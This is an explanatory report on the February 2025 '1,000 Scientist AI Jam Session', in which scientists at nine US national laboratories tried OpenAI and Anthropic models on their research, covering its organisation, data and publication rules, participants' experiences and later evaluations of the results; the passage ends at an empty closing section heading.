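# Lawrence Livermore and the 2025 "1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session"

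## What was the AI Jam Session, and who organised it?

The 1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session (the Jam) was a one-day event on 28 February 2025 at which scientists from US Department of Energy (DOE) laboratories tried out commercial AI models on their own research problems. Nine laboratories hosted it: Argonne, Berkeley, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Princeton Plasma Physics. The models came from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The newest were OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

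### The laboratories and the models

DOE owns the national laboratories and pays contractors to run most of them. Battelle operates Pacific Northwest, for example, and Triad National Security manages Los Alamos. OpenAI put the laboratories' scientific staff at about 15,000 in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025). Much of their work is open science. Brookhaven, for instance, runs an X-ray light source for studying materials and biological samples. But three of the laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons.

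Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, in northern California, works on nuclear stockpile modernisation, fusion energy, AI, cyber security and supercomputing, which were the main areas it presented to the Energy Secretary during a visit in 2025. It has El Capitan, the world's fastest supercomputer that year, and the National Ignition Facility, where lasers first brought a fusion fuel target to ignition. Its physicists were already using other kinds of AI, for example to find better designs for fusion experiments. The general-purpose language models that the two companies brought to the Jam were different in that anyone on the staff could use them by typing a question.

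Most of the interest was in reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through intermediate steps before answering, so that a hard question can get more computation than an easy one. In February 2025 these models were a few months old. OpenAI had released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024, the full o1 in December, and the smaller o3-mini at the end of January. *It's Time to Jam*, Plata and Yazak's account of the day for Brookhaven, reports that participants at the laboratory had o3-mini-high, a setting in which o3-mini reasons for longer, and o1 pro, a version of o1 that uses more computing power for each answer.

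Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out the same week as the Jam. Anthropic presented it as the first "hybrid" reasoning model. The Hill's *Energy Department scientists participate in 'AI Jam' with OpenAI, Anthropic* explained that it could either reply quickly or take longer to give a fuller answer. Carlos Soto, who led a group on AI theory and security at Brookhaven, told Plata and Yazak that the reasoning models looked likely to suit scientists better than earlier chatbots had, though this was still an expectation on the morning of the Jam.

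### Dealings before the Jam

OpenAI's public dealings with the laboratories go back to 10 July 2024, when it and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a study of how scientists could safely use multimodal models (models that handle images or sound as well as text) at the laboratory bench (OpenAI, 2024). Los Alamos planned to give experts a harmless standard protocol and measure how much GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, improved their accuracy and the share of tasks they completed. OpenAI later made clear that concern about biological weapons had motivated the study.

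The contacts then turned from risk towards use. OpenAI's recap of the event, *The First-Ever "Scientist AI Jam Session"*, includes a timeline. Los Alamos published a report on o1-preview on 16 October 2024. Two weeks later, researchers from Livermore and Los Alamos visited OpenAI to discuss what reasoning models could do for national science, and on 6 December OpenAI staff came to Livermore to see the National Ignition Facility. Livermore had therefore been talking to the company for about four months by the time of the Jam. Meanwhile, Argonne had held a smaller jam with o1-preview for its own researchers on 1 November 2024. *EAIRA* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate AI research assistants, draws on that session.

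The largest step came on 30 January 2025, when OpenAI announced that it and Microsoft would install o1 or another model in the same series on Venado, an Nvidia-powered supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at all three NNSA laboratories. The agreement included nuclear security work, with OpenAI reviewing uses selectively and its staff with security clearances advising on safety. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) added that it would move Venado to a classified network. OpenAI made the announcement at a Washington meeting attended by members of Congress, Trump administration representatives and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Axios interpreted the move as part of an effort to work with the new administration (*OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*, 2025).

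The Venado agreement and the Jam had little in common in practice, although they came four weeks apart and OpenAI linked them in its publicity. Participants in the Jam had to bring questions that involved no confidential or sensitive information, while the Venado agreement was meant to make the models available for classified work. That took until the summer, and the National Nuclear Security Administration's announcement, *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025), dates from late August.

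Anthropic's work with DOE had begun with security testing. From April 2024, NNSA specialists "red-teamed" its Claude 3 Sonnet model, meaning they tried to make it fail, to find out whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Axios reported in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) that Anthropic believed no frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) had been brought into a top secret environment before. Anthropic later said that after a year of this testing, it and NNSA began developing safeguards together. It described the Jam, where scientists would seek help with their research, as an extension of the partnership beyond security testing.

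### Who organised it

Accounts differ on who organised the Jam. OpenAI, in *1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025), wrote that it and the laboratories had organised it "together". Anthropic described it as DOE's event. Argonne National Laboratory's *1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session* said that the laboratories were convening it and would explore the two companies' models. Plata and Yazak credited DOE "in cooperation with OpenAI", and Los Alamos National Laboratory, in *Laboratory researchers converge to test and train scientific AI models* (2025), described it as the first event of a nationwide DOE initiative. The Hill named only OpenAI as the organiser.

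Each laboratory registered its own participants and found them rooms. OpenAI gave two 45-minute training webinars, on 6 and 20 February, which Argonne National Laboratory advertised on its registration page. Anthropic offered one on 25 February, three days before the event. Berkeley Lab scheduled OpenAI's instructions for 9.15, straight after the welcome, and at Brookhaven an OpenAI employee, Aaron Wilkowitz, helped people with problems. Court Corley, Pacific Northwest's chief scientist for AI, was one of the main organisers there. OpenAI's recap singles out Rick Stevens, an associate laboratory director at Argonne, as the event's anchor. This is plausible because Argonne had held a jam the previous November, but the recap gives no detail of what Stevens did.

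Together, the accounts suggest that the laboratories ran the event, with OpenAI as their partner in preparing it and Anthropic as a supplier that joined later, or at least less fully. It is hard to tell from any of the accounts what DOE headquarters contributed apart from the Secretary's visit.

Access to the models was uneven for the same reason. Participants at Los Alamos could use both Claude 3.7 and o3-mini, while Berkeley referred anyone who wanted Claude to a separate set of documents. Plata and Yazak wrote that Anthropic had offered Claude to "several labs", but they mentioned only OpenAI models when describing what Brookhaven's scientists used. Any comparison of the two companies' models across the nine sites would therefore have been based on very unequal use. Neither company named the other in its announcement. The trade publication FedScoop updated its story, *With 'AI Jam,' Anthropic,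 OpenAI pursue work at US national labs*, on the same day to note that OpenAI and other companies were also taking part.

Argonne had held an earlier session, so the organisers' description of the Jam as the first of its kind is slightly inexact. Jason Pruet, director of the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, described it more precisely as the first time that more than a thousand scientists from across the laboratories had done this.

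### How many took part

The 1,000 in the title was a target, and published totals vary. The Hill reported nearly 1,000 participants. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) gave over 1,400 in its Data Science Institute newsletter, OpenAI's recap and Berkeley Lab gave about 1,500, and Plata and Yazak gave more than 1,600. Five of the hosts also published figures for their own sites, including Pacific Northwest in *Researchers Put Frontier AI Models Through Paces to See What Sticks* (2025).

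| Host laboratory | Participants on site | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Livermore | over 300 | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory |
| Los Alamos | nearly 250, including nearly 50 from Sandia | Los Alamos National Laboratory |
| Berkeley | about 200 | Berkeley Lab |
| Brookhaven | more than 120 | Plata and Yazak |
| Pacific Northwest | more than 100 | Pacific Northwest National Laboratory |

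These five come to roughly 970. If The Hill's total were right, Argonne, Idaho, Oak Ridge and Princeton would have had a few dozen people between them, which is hard to believe. The Hill and FedScoop both wrote on the day itself and probably took their number from the advance publicity. The higher totals leave somewhere between 430 and 630 people for the four remaining sites, or 110 to 160 each, in line with Brookhaven and Pacific Northwest. About 1,500 is the safest figure. None of the laboratories explained how it had counted, so the gap between 1,400 and 1,600 may come down to something as dull as counting registrations in one place and people in another. (OpenAI itself went back to "more than 1,000" in *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), which is true on any of the later counts.)

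The word "Scientist" in the event's name is also not quite accurate. The Los Alamos group included documentation and support services staff, and a division director at Pacific Northwest took part as a manager curious about what the tools could do for the job.

OpenAI's recap also reports over 4,000 research questions and over 20,000 prompts. For 1,500 people, that averages fewer than three questions each and about five prompts per question. The recap mentions only OpenAI's models, so it is unclear whether the totals include participants' use of Claude.

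### Livermore's part

More than 300 people took part at Livermore, the largest turnout of the five sites in the table and about a fifth of all participants. They worked in teams on data analysis and problem-solving. Brian Spears, then director of the laboratory's AI Innovation Incubator, said the aim was to give staff access to the models and help them learn what they could do with them and "what they can't yet do with them".

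The Incubator's work helps explain why Spears spoke for Livermore. R&D World reported that its leadership team chooses joint projects, builds partnerships with outside organisations, and has plans for shared datasets and open benchmarks (standard tests that anyone can run). Spears also represented Livermore in a video discussion connected with the Jam. According to the description that Kim (2025) reposted in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with AI*, the other speakers were Stevens of Argonne, Corley of Pacific Northwest, Prasanna Balaprakash of Oak Ridge and Alex Carney, a senior researcher at OpenAI, with no one from Anthropic on the panel.

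Spears was more or less describing staff training. A day of hands-on work can succeed as training without producing any quantitative results, even if the models fail at most of what people ask of them. Livermore's newsletter also announced more sessions with AI companies to improve tools for generating hypotheses, automating experiments and writing code.

### The stated aims, and the politics at Oak Ridge

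According to Argonne's registration page, the Jam was to be the first of a series in which the laboratories would gather data on how models perform across realistic research tasks. The results would serve as a "first-pass proxy" for the tools' effect on science, and later sessions would test other companies' models. Oak Ridge National Laboratory also hoped to lay the groundwork for benchmark problems that could guide AI development, according to its article *National labs, industry host 'jam session' to test AI models*. The companies wanted feedback from experts to improve their products, and OpenAI promised a follow-up report on how scientists might use the models.

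These aims are harder to combine than the announcements suggest. Training staff means letting them try whatever they like, but measuring a model requires comparable tasks and an agreed way of scoring the answers. The next section covers how far the day's procedure, and the rules on who could use the data, met those requirements.

The event also had a political side. Energy Secretary Chris Wright and OpenAI's president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, came to meet the participants at Oak Ridge, along with two Tennessee Republicans, Senator Bill Hagerty and Representative Chuck Fleischmann. Wright compared the push for AI with the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs and created Oak Ridge. In a prepared statement, which OpenAI published in its announcement and Plata and Yazak reprinted word for word, he said, "AI development is a race that the United States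 must win." Speaking more loosely to the scientists in the room, he said that the technology was just reaching critical mass and that the world would look very different in three to five years because of their work.

Brockman thanked Wright for supporting collaborations between government and companies, and said he hoped AI would make scientists "10 times or 100 times more effective" in the coming years. The Jam was still under way, so its results could not have supported that figure. Brockman's company, OpenAI, also had a large stake in its relationship with the government. It had released ChatGPT Gov, a version of its chatbot for federal agencies, only weeks earlier, and Axios had noted in January how much time Altman was spending with the Trump team. The Jam also drew congressional interest at Brookhaven, where a member of Representative Nick LaLota's staff observed the event and toured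 the computing facilities with the laboratory's director.

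## How was the day run, and who controlled the results?

Argonne accepted applications from 17 January, about six weeks before the Jam, to 19 February, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *1000-Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025). The same page contains the rules of engagement (the terms for taking part and for using the data). Berkeley closed its list a day earlier than Argonne. Both sites had limited places and warned applicants not to make travel plans until they were confirmed.

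### From application to write-up

Argonne National Laboratory expected participants to have used generative AI before, to know a field related to DOE's missions in depth, and to arrive with their research questions worked out. Teams had to agree on a problem in advance. OpenAI's two webinars covered how the technology worked and how to structure a research question for the session.

The laboratories do not seem to have enforced these requirements strictly. Ben Newton, a data scientist from Sandia who studies the tracks of ships and aircraft, told Los Alamos National Laboratory that he did not use language models much. Inexperience like his matters more in an evaluation than on a training day, because a beginner may get a poor answer from a good model by wording a question badly.

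Under the timetable published by Berkeley Lab (2025), participants were to hear a welcome and OpenAI's instructions, then work on their problems from 9.30 until noon and from 1.00 to 4.00. After these five and a half hours of testing, they had an hour to write up their analysis. Berkeley Lab labelled every working block "Model Assessment". It warned that the agenda might change, and other sites may have divided the day differently. Working conditions also varied. At Pacific Northwest everyone sat in one hall, while photographs from Berkeley Lab show people in conference rooms, at a café table and in easy chairs in a lounge.

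Weiguo Yin, a physicist at Brookhaven, is a good example of a participant with a problem from his own field. He used a paper that he had sent to a journal 17 days earlier. Yin (2025), in *Site-decorated model for unconventional frustrated magnets*, studies a simplified magnet made of a chain of "spins", each of which can point up or down and has a second spin attached to it. At a certain temperature the spins in the chain reverse direction. At the Jam, o3-mini-high checked Yin's derivation and found a neater form of the equation for that temperature. Multiplied out, it reads:

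$$\tanh\frac{A}{T_0} = \tanh\frac{B}{T_0} \cdot \tanh\frac{C}{T_0}$$

Here T₀ is the reversal temperature (in units of energy), A and B are the energies that the external magnetic field gives to a chain spin and to an attached spin, and C is the strength of the coupling between the two. Setting the effective field on the chain to zero gives the equation in a few lines of algebra, so the model had simplified Yin's result without adding new physics. The test was useful because Yin already had the answer and could tell whether the model was right.

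At Los Alamos, Russell Bent could compare the model's code for gas pipelines with versions he had written himself. Plata and Yazak report that Paul Baity of Brookhaven deliberately chose a programming task that was difficult but "still benchmarkable", while his colleague Chuntian Cao worked on an unsolved question about the structure of water. An expert can judge whether an answer to a question like Cao's is reasonable, but can't simply mark it right or wrong.

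OpenAI counted 20,000 prompts, or about 13 per scientist. On Berkeley's timetable, that is one every 25 minutes, which is slow for someone typing into a chatbot. Teamwork probably explains some of this, since three people sharing a laptop would count as three scientists. Participants also had to read the answers and run the code between prompts. If OpenAI's count left out the sessions with Claude, the true total was higher.

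### The rules of engagement

Under the rules, participants were responsible for recording their prompts, the models' outputs, and their own observations and analysis in text that both people and software could read. They could work alone or in small teams (the suggested size was one to three people), partly so that nobody got stuck. They could also use other AI models or tools, for instance to check an answer, if they added a full, labelled record of those runs.

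This material went through three reviews:

1. Participants reviewed their own records and decided what to hand over. The rules encouraged them to share as much as possible, but let them remove anything they had entered by mistake, such as sensitive information or details that identified them.
2. After the laboratories had pooled the records from all the sites, laboratory leaders checked the collection for sensitive or inappropriate material. They then made it available to the participants, the laboratories and the AI companies.
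3. Each company reviewed the sessions that had used its own models and flagged anything that it thought should come out. The result was the approved corpus.

In the second review, laboratory leaders had to check combinations of entries as well as single ones. Weapons laboratories such as Livermore are familiar with this concern, since several harmless facts can reveal something sensitive when combined. Pooling entries makes the problem worse because a scientist at Livermore can't know what a colleague at Los Alamos has typed.

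The published rules for the third review give no criteria for what a company could flag. A company might reasonably want to remove confidential details about its product, but the wording could also cover an embarrassing failure. The rules don't name anyone to settle disagreements either, so it is unclear whether flagged material had to be removed. The laboratories would at least have known what was removed, because they already had the earlier version.

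Once the corpus was final, the laboratories and the companies could both use it for research and to evaluate, develop and train models. The right to train on it was probably the most valuable to the companies, since specialists' questions and comments on the answers are hard to find on the open web. Anthropic wrote that insights from the event would help it improve Claude. Participants knew about the training too, because Argonne's registration page listed sharing outputs for that purpose as an expectation.

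The laboratories could also add to the corpus and share it with companies that joined later jams. A question that a scientist put to o3-mini in February might therefore help train a model from a company that had not taken part. The rules barred any sharing beyond the laboratories, the companies and the participants in the jams.

### Who could publish what

Two further rules dealt with publication. The laboratories and companies had to review any publication based on the approved corpus, and its authors had to cite the Jam and credit the laboratories. This requirement was meant to expire after a number of months, which the published version still listed as "to-be-determined". Under the second rule, published results could not be linked to specific models unless all the participating companies agreed, case by case.

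Under these rules, a company could comment on an unfavourable paper but had no explicit power to stop it. It could keep the models' names out of the paper, including those of its competitor's models. This is a serious restriction, because a reader who learns only that "a reasoning model" failed at some task in early 2025 can't repeat the test. The reader also can't tell whether the finding applies to any model still in use, since companies replace their models every few months.

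In practice, individual participants named models. Yin's paper credits o3-mini-high with the new form of the equation. *Exact Solution of the Frustrated Potts Model with Next-Nearest-Neighbor Interactions* (Yin, 2025), a follow-up inspired by the Jam, names it again and mentions "quite a few errors" in its responses. Brookhaven's press article also names the models its scientists used. Perhaps both companies agreed each time, but it seems more likely that people took the rule to cover only work based on the pooled corpus. If so, a scientist describing one session had more freedom than a team analysing all of them.

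On 1 May 2025, Oak Ridge, one of the Jam's host laboratories, held a one-day workshop whose results were reported much more openly than the Jam's. Fourteen teams tried ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models on problems in nuclear energy. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues, 2025) reports the results team by team, with a table of outcomes and limitations for each. It names the model even for small failures, such as the cropped diagrams that one team got from ChatGPT-4.5, and reports that no team produced code ready for real use. Readers can see which tasks went wrong and how, although the teams were describing their own sessions and had no control group. Reporting in this detail was also far easier with 14 teams than it would have been for the Jam.

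### The Jam as a test of the models

Judging by the published rules, Oak Ridge National Laboratory overstated the event's rigor when it wrote that the nine laboratories had come together to "systematically evaluate" the models. The participants were volunteers, so they were probably more interested in the models than their colleagues were. They also picked their own problems. Some may have chosen tasks they expected a language model to do well, and others may have tried to make it fail, so the share of successes would depend as much on the choice of problems as on the models.

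There was no control group either. Measuring whether a model saves time requires some scientists to do comparable work without it. Otherwise, a participant who reports saving three hours is comparing the time the job took with a guess about how long it would have taken without the model.

The public rules also don't include a common scoring scale. Participants were asked for observations, analysis and notes, so one person might write a page of detailed criticism and another just "worked well". The laboratories may have handed out scoring forms on the day, but the published rules don't mention any. Argonne's researchers were thinking about the problem at the time. *EAIRA*, which has two Livermore scientists among its authors, concluded that a handful of overall scores allows only a high-level evaluation. It recommended noting which skills each prompt requires and scoring every response, and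 suggested that this would be feasible at specially organised sessions, a description that fits the Jam.

The same paper describes a stricter method, the "lab-style" experiment, in which a researcher gives the same prompts to several models and an expert assesses every answer. One such experiment tested models on how to save a language model's state during training without slowing the training. GPT-4o needed five prompts to reach the key insight, while o1-preview, with an added science-oriented instruction, needed one. The Jam could not produce many such comparisons because participants did not have to give two models the same question.

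Lab-style experiments are laborious, and the first three took about 20 hours of interaction for roughly 100 prompts. But the Jam had much more time available. If every site followed Berkeley's timetable, 1,500 people had more than 8,000 hours for testing in total. If each participant had spent the first half-hour on a shared set of problems for their field, scored on an agreed scale, the laboratories would have had comparable results from about 750 hours of testing, with most of the day left for exploration.

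Even without scores, the corpus could support what *EAIRA* calls a field-style experiment, the study of many real exchanges between researchers and a model. Analysts in these studies look for indirect signs of trouble, such as a user who keeps rephrasing a question or gives up. The first review makes the corpus less suitable for this, because participants decided what to share and were probably least likely to tidy up and submit an unproductive session at the end of the day.

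Training on the corpus also conflicts with Oak Ridge's hope that the jams would lead to benchmark problems, because a problem is of little use for testing a model that has already trained on it. The usual remedy is to withhold some questions. *EAIRA* describes a plan to do this for its own multiple-choice benchmark and suggests withholding around 70% of new questions from the public. The Jam's rules let the companies train on the whole approved corpus, with nothing held back.

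The design still had advantages over the standard tests of the time. Many of those tests used fixed questions with known answers, which can leak into a model's training data. At the Jam, scientists brought problems from their current work, some of them unpublished or unsolved, and could follow up when an answer looked wrong. They were also qualified to notice subtle mistakes that a general reader or an automatic marker would miss. The range of topics was unusually wide, and at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory alone it included cyber security, power grids, chemical conversion and soil microbe sampling. Anthropic fairly called this kind of testing "more authentic". It is a good way to learn what scientists want from a model and how the model fails them, but a poor way to measure how often it fails.

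The protection of sensitive data was another strength, and a necessary one for Livermore. The Jam banned sensitive questions, and participants and then laboratory leaders checked the records before the companies received them. As a result, the Jam tested the models only on the open part of each laboratory's work, which leaves out much of what Livermore does, since stockpile modernisation is a central task there. At the Oak Ridge workshop, Almeldein and colleagues listed the lack of access to in-house nuclear data and restricted software as the most significant limitation across their projects, and the teams that relied on such software could not get the models to write working input files for it. A laboratory whose daily work depends on restricted codes could easily have had a more encouraging day at the Jam than it would have had with its usual problems.

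## How useful and reliable did the scientists find the models?

Most of the scientists who publicly described the Jam found the models quick and helpful with small programming jobs and background reading, but much less helpful with the hard parts of their own research. There are about fifteen accounts, one for every hundred participants, and nearly all come from the press offices of Brookhaven, Los Alamos and Pacific Northwest. Press offices choose whom to quote and have little reason to pick someone who got nothing useful from the day. Brookhaven's article is the most informative of the three because it includes several failures.

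### Code and literature

Russell Bent of Los Alamos National Laboratory gave one of the most positive accounts. He wanted code that models how natural gas moves through pipelines. He first asked the model to summarise how academic papers formulate this as an optimisation problem, and he told the laboratory that it correctly identified many of the formulations. It then wrote code that could go straight into his existing program.

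Dean Hidas, who works on the brightness of Brookhaven's X-ray source, was also impressed by the tools that the models wrote for him. He then gave them a series of related mathematical problems, each a little harder than the last. This is a good way to find the difficulty at which a model starts to fail, which a single problem can't show. According to Plata and Yazak, Hidas found that the results varied between models. The models could save him a lot of time on some tasks, but they weren't ready for the more difficult problems his group was working on. The article doesn't include the problems he used, so nobody else can repeat the test.

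Milinda Abeykoon, who runs one of the experimental stations at the same X-ray source, left the session with an unfinished script. A detector close to a sample records a wide range of angles but squeezes the peaks together, while a distant one records a narrow range in finer detail. Abeykoon wanted to use measurements at a few distances to simulate a pattern with both the wide range and the fine detail. The early results were promising, but the script still needed testing on real and artificial data, because code like this can run without errors and still produce a convincing pattern that is wrong.

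The scientists had mixed views on the models' knowledge of the literature. Kuan-Chieh Hsu of Brookhaven thought the model did "super well" at collecting and summarising information. But when he asked it for new solutions to a computing performance problem without giving it any data, it did not produce any. Liguo Wang, from the laboratory's centre for imaging biological molecules, said the models brought up points his team had not considered but had no information on some of the publications the team asked about. Bent's good experience may therefore be partly due to his subject, if the main papers on gas networks were in the model's training data.

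### Paul Baity's test

Paul Baity, a senior researcher in computing at Brookhaven, gave the most detailed account. Before the Jam, he had used ChatGPT for short pieces of Python code and knew that it sometimes made mistakes. For the event, he chose G4CMP, an open-source program that simulates how vibrations and electric charges travel through silicon and other materials. Physicists treat these vibrations as particles called phonons. Baity wanted to add quasiparticles, disturbances in a material that also behave like particles, and to model how phonons interact with them.

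The model started quickly, writing the files that define the new particle, but it gave the particle the wrong spin. Spin is a fixed quantum property, so the mistake was easy to correct. It was also easy to overlook, and a simulation that uses the wrong spin can give wrong results even if the rest of the code works.

Baity then asked the model which of the program's files should use the new definitions. It couldn't work this out, so he eventually had to direct it to the files where the interaction code belonged. Fixing errors took essentially the rest of the day. He finished with code that models the interactions, but Plata and Yazak do not report whether he checked its output against a known result.

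Baity concluded that the model was useful for writing a bare-bones program for a very specific task, or for fixing minor errors. He thought that for moderately complex code, prompting the model would probably take as long as doing the task himself. This is one person's estimate, though he had spent a full day on one problem. The model could write new files from scratch, which requires little knowledge of the surrounding program, but it struggled to fit new code into a large existing program. Bent's code was easy to integrate, perhaps because it was more self-contained.

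### Unsolved problems

Chuntian Cao worked with Deyu Lu on the X-ray structure factor of water, which describes how water scatters X-rays at different angles. They wanted to know whether adding information about electron positions would bring simulations closer to experiments. The model gave values for how single atoms scatter X-rays that agreed with the databases, and it explained the usual steps of the calculation, both of which are in the existing literature. There are few earlier studies on the electron positions, and the model touched on that topic but "did not really solve it".

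Cao called the result "partially workable" and was not very disappointed, since nobody had solved the problem before. But she said she might bring coding questions instead of physics to another jam. Weiguo Yin succeeded with o3-mini-high, but he had asked it to check and simplify something he had already derived.

### Reliability and enthusiasm

Kipton Barros, who does mathematical work in theoretical physics at Los Alamos, was already using AI tools before the Jam. He found them especially good for learning about areas outside his expertise. He was still concerned about their reliability, although he thought the newer reasoning models were improving it. These remarks are in some tension, because a researcher new to a field gains the most from a quick explanation but is also the least likely to notice an error in it.

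The most positive accounts came from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Nathan Hodas, who led the laboratory's work on generative AI, said the day had "won over a lot of AI skeptics". One of them was Bob Runkle, a division director who had not been impressed by AI before. He jumped to his feet to show Hodas his result and said he was stunned by the quality of the data. The laboratory does not explain what he had asked or whether anyone checked the answer. Nancy Washton, a chemist who helps teach colleagues about AI, said, "I can do five times as much working with AI." This was her impression of working with AI in general, which the Jam did not measure.

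Livermore had the largest published turnout, but the lab's newsletter does not quote any of its participants on how their tests went. The only quotation is from Brian Spears, about the purpose of the day. The newsletter says the event identified strengths and limitations of AI but does not name any.

### Two trials of o1-preview in 2024

Two trials from the autumn before the Jam produced numerical results, but both used o1-preview, an earlier and weaker reasoning model than those available in February 2025.

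The first grew out of a research meeting at the University of Michigan that Los Alamos staff were attending when OpenAI released o1-preview. It began the next day, 13 September 2024. Pruet, Duraisamy and colleagues asked almost twenty researchers to choose a meaningful technical problem and try to solve it with the model by the following Wednesday (*Implications of new Reasoning Capabilities for Science and Security*, 2024). The researchers worked on 16 problems and scored the model on each from 1 to 5 for novelty, effect on productivity, solution quality, strength as a colleague and importance to their team.

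The solution was acceptable or better in 80% of the projects and strong or better in 40%. Most researchers compared the model to a master's or PhD student, and nearly all said it had made them significantly more productive. Novelty ratings were generally modest. All but one researcher rated access to the model as important or essential, but they were asked to include the improvements they expected over the next few years.

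Some of the time savings were large. One researcher finished a project on the geometry of colour in two days instead of an estimated two weeks, despite having to correct a sign error. Another cut about a day of tedious algebra to an hour, including time to check the result. Pruet and colleagues observed that such gains seem to depend strongly on how quickly the user can check an answer. When checking was harder, the model could hinder the work. It made critical errors in a test on control theory and kept presenting wrong solutions as correct. In a test on combustion, it often slowed the researcher down unless closely guided.

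The project closest to Livermore's work was on inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers compress a small capsule of fuel. The researcher asked o1-preview and GPT-4o to choose materials and layer thicknesses, ran each design through a simulation, reported how many neutrons it produced and asked for a better design. More neutrons mean more fusion. The researcher hoped for over 10¹⁷ neutrons, and after about ten simulations each, both models had reached designs that produced near or above 10¹⁶. In earlier work, the same researcher had achieved well over 10¹⁸ with Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that uses the results so far to choose each new trial.

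The models' designs were therefore roughly a hundred times worse than the best ones from an existing method, although that method probably had many more attempts. The researcher was still "very impressed", mainly by o1-preview as a partner for discussing ideas. Both judgements can be correct, but a survey that measured only satisfaction would have recorded a success and missed the gap in performance.

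The same researcher noticed that some explanations sounded expert but were wrong. For example, o1-preview recommended adding a heavy element to the capsule's outer layer on the grounds that the extra X-rays would reduce early heating of the fuel, when they actually increase it. The researcher, who had some background in the physics but was not a specialist, warned that such errors were "just wrong enough to be able to miss", especially for people working quickly. This is the danger of using a model to explore an unfamiliar field, as Barros did.

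Pruet and colleagues said that their study was not rigorous and that no survey experts had helped design the questions. Jason Pruet, the study's first author, was less cautious about the Jam a few months later, when he told Los Alamos National Laboratory that, "based on the energy in the room", the answer about the models' power seemed clear.

Argonne's jam on 1 November 2024 was larger. The *EAIRA* paper reports participants' answers to five questions about 180 conversations with o1-preview. It found that 59% noted better productivity, 50% rated the solutions as strong or exceptional, and 21% saw notable novelty. The solution ratings are close to those in the Los Alamos study, and in both the model did better on productivity than on new ideas. But the share reporting a productivity gain was well below the "nearly all" in the Los Alamos study. The Los Alamos group mostly had three working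 days to learn how to get good answers, which may account for some of the difference.

### Using a model as the judge

Argonne also analysed 125 transcripts from its November session using "LLM-as-a-judge", a method in which a second language model assesses the answers in a conversation according to written instructions. This method identified weaknesses in o1-preview's responses far faster than a panel of experts could have. The *EAIRA* paper warned that people still needed to validate these findings.

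The argument for the method is that finding a mistake can be easier than avoiding one. Argonne's Franck Cappello gave an example in a September 2025 talk, also titled *EAIRA*. Perplexity, an AI search service, and Meta's Llama 4 model both answered that the word "strawberry" contains one letter g. When Perplexity reviewed Llama's answer, it spelled out the word and correctly concluded that the word has no g.

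In the Los Alamos fusion test, GPT-4o claimed that gold would improve compression of the fuel by heating it early, but early heating makes the fuel harder to compress. A model with the same misunderstanding would probably accept that claim when scoring another model's answer. GPT-4o was one of the two models that Argonne used to score the answers from the Jam.

### Argonne's analysis of the Jam

Argonne researchers released some results from the Jam's data in slides. *Language Model Evaluation and Safety for Scientific Tasks* (Madireddy, 2025) gave the totals in August, and Cappello added more figures in September. The data covered more than 2,800 problems and 15,000 assessed responses, including 720 problems from Argonne. That is roughly three quarters of the 4,000 questions and 20,000 prompts OpenAI counted. Participants contributed their records voluntarily, so some of the missing ones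 may come from sessions that people chose not to share. Participants also selected the skill each problem tested, so there was at least some common system for recording the work.

Cappello's slides show that participants used OpenAI's models much more than Anthropic's. Of about 6,300 recorded uses, 56% were of o3-mini (counting both its settings), 19% were of o1-pro, and 6% were of all versions of Claude combined. The scores are averages over all the records and are not broken down by model, in keeping with the Jam's rule on naming models in published results.

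Those scores depend heavily on the marking scheme. When the judge model marked the responses from 1 to 5, the average across skills was about 2.8. When it marked them from 1 to 10, the average was about 8.1. The two become comparable if each is expressed as a share of the distance from the lowest possible mark to the highest:

$$\frac{2.8-1}{5-1} = 0.45 \qquad\qquad \frac{8.1-1}{10-1} \approx 0.79$$

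Both results cover the whole collection, but the first is slightly below the middle of its scale and the second is close to the top. This is probably because the instructions for the 10-point scale were easier to satisfy. The example criteria in the slides are whether the model understands statistical significance and can distinguish correlation from causation, and a model can do both but still get a research problem wrong.

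Cappello reported that the lower score held up when o1 replaced GPT-4o as the judge, which makes it less likely that the score was a quirk of one model. But both judges came from OpenAI, as did most of the models they marked, so they could easily miss the same errors. Experts would need to mark a sample of the same responses before either average could be treated as a grade. Cappello called field-style experiments "just nascent" and said researchers still had to work out what to record and how to diagnose a model's weaknesses from its conversations.

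An expert review in the same slides better shows how correct the models were, although it covers only one problem. Argonne worked with David Keyes of KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, on a simplified calculation of air flowing at close to the speed of sound. Shock waves can form in such a flow and cause a simple numerical method to produce false oscillations. One remedy is "upwinding", which accounts for the direction in which information travels through the flow. In 2024, none of the models tested suggested upwinding without a hint. For their general approach to the problem, Claude 3 and Llama 3 got a C, GPT-4o a D and GPT-3.5 an F.

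In 2025 the team tried the problem on o1-pro and Claude 3.7 with extended reasoning, both of which some participants had used at the Jam. The reviewer was impressed by a year's progress and would have given a PhD student good grades for the written discussion, but neither model's code would have handled the shock correctly.

### Models in 2026

By 2026, models could do much more of the work that had taken up Baity's day. In their slides *Evaluation of AI Model Scientific Skills*, Cappello, Getty and colleagues (2026) describe coding agents, in which a model has access to files and a terminal and plans, writes, tests and corrects code in a loop. Such a model can search a program for the right files itself. They also report that the best score on ARC-AGI 2, a set of visual puzzles that test reasoning, had risen from under 5% to 85%. These puzzles have definite answers, so they are far easier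 to mark than Cao's question about water. Cappello and colleagues call the steady rise in benchmark scores "benchmaxing", a word for tuning models to do well on tests.

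## What came of it, at Livermore and across the laboratories?

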